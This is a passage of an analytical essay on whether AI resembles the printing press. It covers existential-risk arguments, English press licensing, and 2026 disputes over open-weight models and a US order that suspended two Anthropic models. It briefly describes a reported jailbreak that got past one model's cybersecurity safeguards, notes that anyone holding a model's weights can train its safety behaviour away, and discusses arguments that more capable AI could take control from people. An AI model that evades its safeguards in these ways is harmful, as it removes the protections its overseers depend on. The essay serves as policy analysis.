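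However, a proof doesn't show that the system has aims of its own, and the fear of losing control is mostly about aims. The cultural-technology view is more plausible on this point, at least for a model that only answers questions. But it helps LeCun less than it seems to, because he wants to build a different kind of system. He told *Le Point* that intelligence means perceiving a situation, planning and acting to reach a goal, and that he had no doubt machines would match human intelligence. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he said in July 2026 that language models handle sequences of symbols well but won't reach real intelligence, which is why he left Meta to found AMI, which builds "world models" meant to understand physical reality as a child or an animal does. If such systems work, they will be close to the exception that Farrell and colleagues allow. So even if LeCun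 is right that today's models are like printing, this doesn't support the claim that future ones will be safe.

### Mistakes that leave survivors

Harari's other objection was that humanity might not survive its mistakes with AI. In *Le Point* he called Nazism, communism and the two world wars failed experiments in building industrial societies. People learned from them, he said, only because the technology of the time was too weak to destroy everyone. LeCun answered that the same could be said of every technological revolution, and gave the example of the press, which had divided Europe before bringing it the Enlightenment. Harari agreed about the Enlightenment and the wars, but said the press "wasn't powerful enough" to destroy humanity. He doubted that humanity would survive another round of religious wars if they were fought with AI and nuclear bombs.

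LeCun had also predicted that countries which use AI to control people would fall behind, as the Ottomans did after prohibiting printing. Harari called this wishful thinking. He pointed out that Nazi Germany led the West in rockets and jet aircraft, and that it defeated France in 1940 although France and Britain together had the stronger economies. He added that repressive states can do enormous damage even if they lose in the end.

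LeCun partly accepted the point about scale. He told TIME in 2023 that the press had let people with bad intentions spread misinformation, but that its benefits were so overwhelming that society might want to live with such risks. He then conceded that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". He thought they were wrong because current AI posed no such risk, and he again compared later systems with jet aircraft, which engineers had made safe over decades. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during that trial and error. Aviation could improve after those deaths, but nobody would be left to learn from a first accident that killed everyone.

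Given this concession, people have to judge the risk of irrecoverable loss before they can use the comparison. On the earlier expected-value formula, going ahead is worth it only if *p*, the probability of that loss, is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If, for illustration, the loss *L* is a thousand times as large as the benefit *B*, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. In the Munk Debate LeCun put the risk on a level with an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark took to be about one in 100 million, according to von Wendt. Alexander's estimate in 2023 was 33 per cent. Under the illustrative assumption, people should go ahead if they accept LeCun's figure but not if they accept Alexander's, whatever happened in the fifteenth century.

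The printing press is a stronger precedent for harms that societies can survive. It is a reasonable case to study if the worry is false news or a loss of respect for experts, and it is evidence for patience rather than prohibition. The pause letter raised such worries alongside extinction, so LeCun's comparison is a better reply to some of its signatories than to others.

### Priests who build presses

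LeCun compared his critics to priests and sultans with a position to protect and, according to TIME, likened existential fears to those of an "apocalyptic cult". A motive of that kind matters when listeners can't check the reasons for a warning and must decide whom to trust, although it can't make the warning false. It is sensible to be wary of someone who predicts a danger and sells protection against it.

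The clerical analogy fits AI poorly by that test. Hinton spent decades on the neural networks he now warns about, and he left Google in the spring of 2023 as he began to speak publicly about the danger. Unlike a scribe who attacked the press to defend his trade, Hinton was casting doubt on his own life's work. When TIME asked LeCun why they disagreed, he said that Hinton thought language models were smarter than LeCun did, and was a little more optimistic about how they might lead to human-level AI. LeCun did not mention power or dogma. The disagreement he described is about the technology and could be settled by evidence.

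Executives who warn about their own products face a different suspicion, that they talk of superhuman machines to make the products sound impressive. Farrell and colleagues come close to this when they complain that both optimists and pessimists inside the technology industry promote the story of superintelligent agents. But this suspicion is about a sales motive, and the history of the Church has no bearing on it. LeCun also had an interest, and acknowledged that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent". These motives are not evidence about whether a system more capable than people would stay under human control.

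### If nobody can foresee the effects

The economist Tyler Cowen used printing mainly to argue that nobody can predict the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody at the time had any real idea of what the press would change. His essay of March 2023 was later reprinted by The Free Press as Cowen (2023), *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He conceded even more harm from printing than LeCun did, adding the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao to the wars of religion, but said that anyone replaying history would still take the press "in a heartbeat". For AI he recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He thought that people who construct long arguments for doom talk themselves into it, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways in which things might hold together.

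Cowen wrote that the quiet decades Americans had enjoyed were ending anyway, and that forgoing AI would mean upheaval without its benefits. He therefore did not infer that society should wait and see. He ruled out international agreement and did not want China to lead. He also supported technical work on AI safety and had funded some.

Cowen's use of the printing press conflicts with LeCun's. If the press shows that nobody can foresee what such a technology will do, LeCun can't use it to predict a new renaissance. Cowen's essay has the same problem, because he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad.

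In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander argued that the essay commits the fallacy of reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, he wrote, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a one percent chance wouldn't help either, since the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

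Alexander then considered whether Cowen might be relying on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. Anthropologists might dispute that history, but the example shows that the base rate depends on which past cases are counted as similar. The comparison with printing is reassuring only if AI is like earlier inventions, which is the point in dispute. Alexander is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50 per cent. Someone totally uncertain about three rival outcomes can't give each of them 50 per cent,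 and his own starship example shows that the probability depends heavily on how one divides up the possibilities.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen about almost everything except advanced AI. In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he wrote that nearly every invention of the past 10,000 years had been good, as had most of the inventions that societies suppressed. But he said that printing spread slowly and that most Europeans could have lived through the decades before the Reformation without noticing the new technology. He guessed that people in 1440 could have made good broad predictions, and that many did. The record partly supports him, since the archbishop of Mainz was right to expect trouble from untrained readers of scripture, though even he did not foresee the wars.

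Mowshowitz thought it was safe enough to make the broad prediction that much more capable things tend to take control from less capable ones. Earlier tools left all the planning to people, but AI would do some of it. He didn't think it mattered whether models have aims of their own, because people were already building software to turn GPT into an agent and would give it goals. That is a serious answer to the cultural-technology view, which is more about what models are than what people will make with them. He also used agnosticism against Cowen, arguing that if we know nothing about the values of future machines, most possible values leave no place for humans. This goes too far, because developers train an AI on human writing and judgements rather than picking its values at random. The dispute is over how well that training works.

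Mowshowitz answered the claim that upheaval is coming anyway by using Cowen's image of a plane that might not land. He wrote that if everyone must board some plane eventually, the time to work on aircraft safety is before they board.

### Is "AI is different" too easy an answer?

Each of these replies rests on a claim that AI differs from printing in some way that matters. By 2026 some participants in the debate had come to distrust this kind of reply. They complained that whatever precedent a sceptic offers, someone can imagine a future AI powerful enough to make it irrelevant. In their view, the difference then follows from a definition of intelligence rather than from observation, and the imagined system is so vague that people can make it differ in whatever way they need. They also argued that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair predictions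 about a machine that does not exist should inspire even less confidence.

The complaint is fair against anyone who says only that "AI is different", but it is weaker against a difference that people can check. Harari named one in 2023 when he said that AI would create and not merely copy, and the mathematics of 2026 supports his claim. The complaint also doesn't make a weak precedent stronger. Television's failure to automate office work is a poor reason to think AI won't, because AI, unlike television, can do some of the tasks.

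Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), three Google researchers, offer a way to make such comparisons precise in *AI is (not) the new*. They ask at what stage in the life of knowledge a technology acts, on what principle it organises knowledge, and by what technical means. They also separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on choices and institutions. For printing, the ability to make thousands of identical copies was structural, while the split in the Church was contingent because it needed translators and the protection of princes. For language models, they count the blurring of sources as structural, since a model merges its sources in training before it produces an answer, but they allow that people can dispute which consequences are structural.

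The framework was designed for questions about culture and can't supply a probability of extinction, but it does apply to LeCun's story. Under it, the wars of religion and the Enlightenment are both contingent, so a new renaissance wouldn't follow just because AI, like the press, spreads knowledge. LeCun would have to say which choices and institutions are going to bring it about.

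## From pausing research to restricting access, 2024 to 2026

LeCun thinks a new renaissance would come through models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. He argued for such models at the UN Security Council around the end of 2024. Over the next two years he used the printing-press comparison mainly against limits on who may use advanced AI, though he continued to oppose calls to slow its development.

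### Open weights and LeCun's interest in them

A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access to the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* explains that a developer that releases the weights may still keep the training code and data private. However, the developer can no longer see what users do with the model or cut them off.

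LeCun has a professional stake in keeping open models legal. Inside Meta, which he left at the end of 2025, he had argued vehemently for releasing the weights of Llama 2, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He now chairs AMI Labs, a French company that raised €1 billion in early 2026 and that TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) describes as open source. He also promotes Project Tapestry, in which partners from many countries train one shared model that anyone may adapt. Each partner keeps its own data and passes on only the parameters learned from it. The participants include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell the chips needed for such work.

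### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic had earlier called Mythos too dangerous for broad release, then built Fable on it with safeguards meant to keep users from Mythos's full cybersecurity abilities (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

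Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. It said officials had offered only oral evidence, of a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It argued that other companies' models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

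The Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* that the department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The official who oversees export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

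Some critics thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". The *Financial Times* found that about five words per thousand in Anthropic's public statements in 2026 were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in OpenAI's. Ars Technica republished the comparison in *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The count doesn't show whether Anthropic's warnings were true.

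Less than a week after the order, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun compared it with banning the printing press. He said the press had let everyone read the Bible and made people smarter, and that generative AI does the same. TechCentral.ie quotes his summary as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." In a conversation with Steven Levy at the same fair, he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, and said that anyone who blocks AI as too dangerous is "a medieval obscurantist". He could consistently defend the public's access to Anthropic's models while attacking Anthropic, since he objects to anyone deciding who gets access. But the two positions concern different policies. The government had stopped a company from selling a closed product, while LeCun was accusing companies of trying to outlaw open ones.

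LeCun made the argument at greater length in a speech at UN Open Source Week, transcribed by Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He said that limiting access to AI for security reasons was, "to some extent", like limiting the use of the press in the fifteenth century, and "akin to medieval obscurantism". He also continued to reject calls to slow AI development. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that, with suitable safety standards, building AI was safer than building jet aircraft, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

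### The quarrel with Dario Amodei

Open weights became a national issue in July, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging it not to restrict them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign.

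Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures: keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another model), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

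LeCun was not persuaded. On 22 November he replied on X to a post with an old video of Amodei in the Senate. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes him as saying that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that open models would become illegal and "he would stay in control". LeCun likened this to the Ottomans banning the press for Arabic to keep control of dogma. This had been his original explanation for the supposed ban, though in 2024 he had attributed it to the calligraphers' trade.

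The video came from a Senate Judiciary Committee panel hearing on 25 July 2023. Amodei argued there that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, revoke a user's access and change what the model will do. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, quotes him as saying that after an uncontrolled release "there is no ability to do that. It is entirely out of your hands". LeCun's reply addressed Amodei's motives but not this argument. Amodei's description of open weights is hard to dispute, whatever one thinks the law should do about them.

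The point about GPT-2 is stronger. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then vice-president of research, held back the full version of that model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91 and a smaller version that OpenAI had released in August scored 6.72, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). Holding back the full version seems to have achieved little. But a single false alarm about a very weak model is poor evidence about the models of 2026.

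Anthropic's proposal would leave most open models alone, and Amodei would exempt less capable ones from testing entirely. But the rule would burden open models more than closed ones, because if a capable model failed its tests, a closed developer could add monitoring and try again, while an open developer would have fewer remedies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. Commercial interest does not explain everything, though, since Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and both signed the letter.

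### Censorship and monopoly in England

LeCun's suspicion that safety rules will protect established companies has a better historical precedent than the Ottoman story. In 1557 Queen Mary granted a charter that limited printing in England to members of the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, and printers with a royal licence. In it she complained of seditious and heretical books, and many historians have read the charter as a bargain in which the guild received a monopoly in return for censoring books for the Crown.

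Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, thinks this is too simple. Only about fifty of the roughly 1,600 entries in the guild's register from 1557 to 1571 record official approval. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, confirmed the charter almost unchanged, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which suggests that neither side took it very seriously as a tool of censorship. The clear link between the guild's property and control of the press came later, in a decree of 1566.

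Parliament combined the two most fully in the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*. Before printing a book, a printer had to enter it in the guild's register and get a licence. The Lord Chancellor or senior judges licensed law books, a Secretary of State licensed history and politics, and the archbishop of Canterbury or bishop of London licensed most of the rest. The licenser kept a copy to prevent changes to the text after approval. The Act also cut the number of master printers to twenty and required carpenters, smiths and type-founders to notify the guild before making a press or casting type for one.

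The Act lapsed for good in 1695, mostly for commercial reasons. The philosopher John Locke had complained to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, that the guild's "lazy, ignorant" members used their monopoly on Latin authors to sell badly printed books at excessive prices. The Commons gave similar reasons for refusing to renew the Act. They also objected that it had failed in its purpose, and they said little about freedom of speech (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*).

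In *Understanding technology regulation through history* (2025), Ali Ekber Cinar, a legal scholar at McGill University, draws lessons for AI from English press law between the 1470s and the first copyright statute in 1710. Rulers welcomed printing until it threatened their interests, and then restricted it. Printers and the state formed an alliance that only political upheaval could break, and whose interests the law served depended largely on money. Cinar concludes that people needed both economic power and a direct stake in the technology to influence the rules, and that preventing monopoly and censorship required a wide range of interest groups.

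The part of Cinar's account about economic power fits Locke awkwardly, since he spoke for book-buyers and got his way through a friend in Parliament. But the account fairly accurately describes the AI dispute of 2026, in which rich companies are on both sides and the public is mostly absent. It supports LeCun's worry about rules that established companies help to write, but it isn't a case for leaving AI unregulated, because Cinar proposes bringing more groups into regulation. He also warns that AI has no direct parallel in scale or speed, and he offers the history to help readers notice patterns, not as a source of policies.

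### Which restriction resembles which

A research pause has no close counterpart in the history of printing. The equivalent of the pause letter's request would have been an order to stop improving the press while printers kept using existing presses. None of the Church, Ottoman or English measures did that. England's limit of twenty master printers held back the industry's growth, but Parliament's purpose was to prevent seditious books.

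Mandatory testing before release is much more like prior censorship, because in both cases officials examine a work before the public may have it. An English licenser certified that a book contained nothing against the Christian faith or the state, while Amodei wants testers to look for cyber, biological and alignment risks. A government with the power to block dangerous models could still abuse it to block unwelcome opinions, and the history of English licensing is a good reason to worry about that. Anyone can also alter an open-weights model after it has passed, a problem the licenser solved for books by keeping a copy.

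The June order came after Fable's release, when hundreds of millions of people already had access to it. It most resembles the royal proclamations that Elizabeth I issued against particular books, which Deazley describes as ad hoc and reactive. Its exclusion of people by nationality also recalls travellers' reports that the Ottomans kept Jews and Christians from printing in Arabic type, although the reported ban applied to printers and the order applied to users of a model. LeCun's comparison fits this restriction better than it fitted the pause letter.

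A company that keeps its own weights closed leaves others free to compete, like a printer who sells books but won't lend out his type. It would resemble the Stationers' Company only if the law kept competitors out. Anthropic's policy on chips also has an uncomfortable precedent in the 1662 Act, which tried to control printing through its equipment. The Act required only notice to the guild, whereas Amodei wants to deny Chinese developers the chips altogether.

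### Information and action

LeCun's main argument at the UN was about the power AI assistants could give their owners. People increasingly ask these assistants questions instead of consulting libraries or primary sources, and he expects people to get nearly all their information through them. If a handful of American and Chinese companies own the assistants, those companies' languages, values and political leanings will shape what everyone else learns. This would happen even if the companies meant well, because no AI system can be unbiased. LeCun's remedy is to have many different assistants, just as democracies have many newspapers. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model from scratch, so they need an open one to build on.

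The June withdrawal considerably strengthens this argument. One government department cut off every foreign user of two leading models with a single letter, which it could not have done to people who had the weights on their own machines. A school or newspaper abroad that relied on one of these models would have had no say. Amodei himself agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control.

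But the feature that protects users from a government also protects someone who is using a model to do harm. A book can only inform a reader, who still needs the skill to act, while a model can do part of the work. The June dispute was about a task, finding and fixing software flaws, rather than a fact someone might look up. LeCun told Levy that language models spread knowledge rather than generate it, but at the UN he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said they can invent new things "a little bit". Coding is the ability that worried the officials, so his comparison is least convincing when applied to the restriction he was responding to.

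LeCun thinks people greatly exaggerate these dangers. He points out that email brought spam and scams, and that people dealt with them. In Seoul he added that developers can fine-tune a language model so that it doesn't give dangerous answers. This safeguard works better for closed models, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it away. Defenders can fight spam by repeatedly improving their filters, but not every threat is like spam. Amodei fears that in biology an attack could come quickly while a defence would take years. He does not claim to know this, and wants tests to settle it before release.

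On software, the evidence from June partly supports LeCun's position. Anthropic said that the ability officials objected to was already widely available and that defenders used it daily to keep systems safe. If so, withdrawing the two models took a tool away from defenders and did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models.
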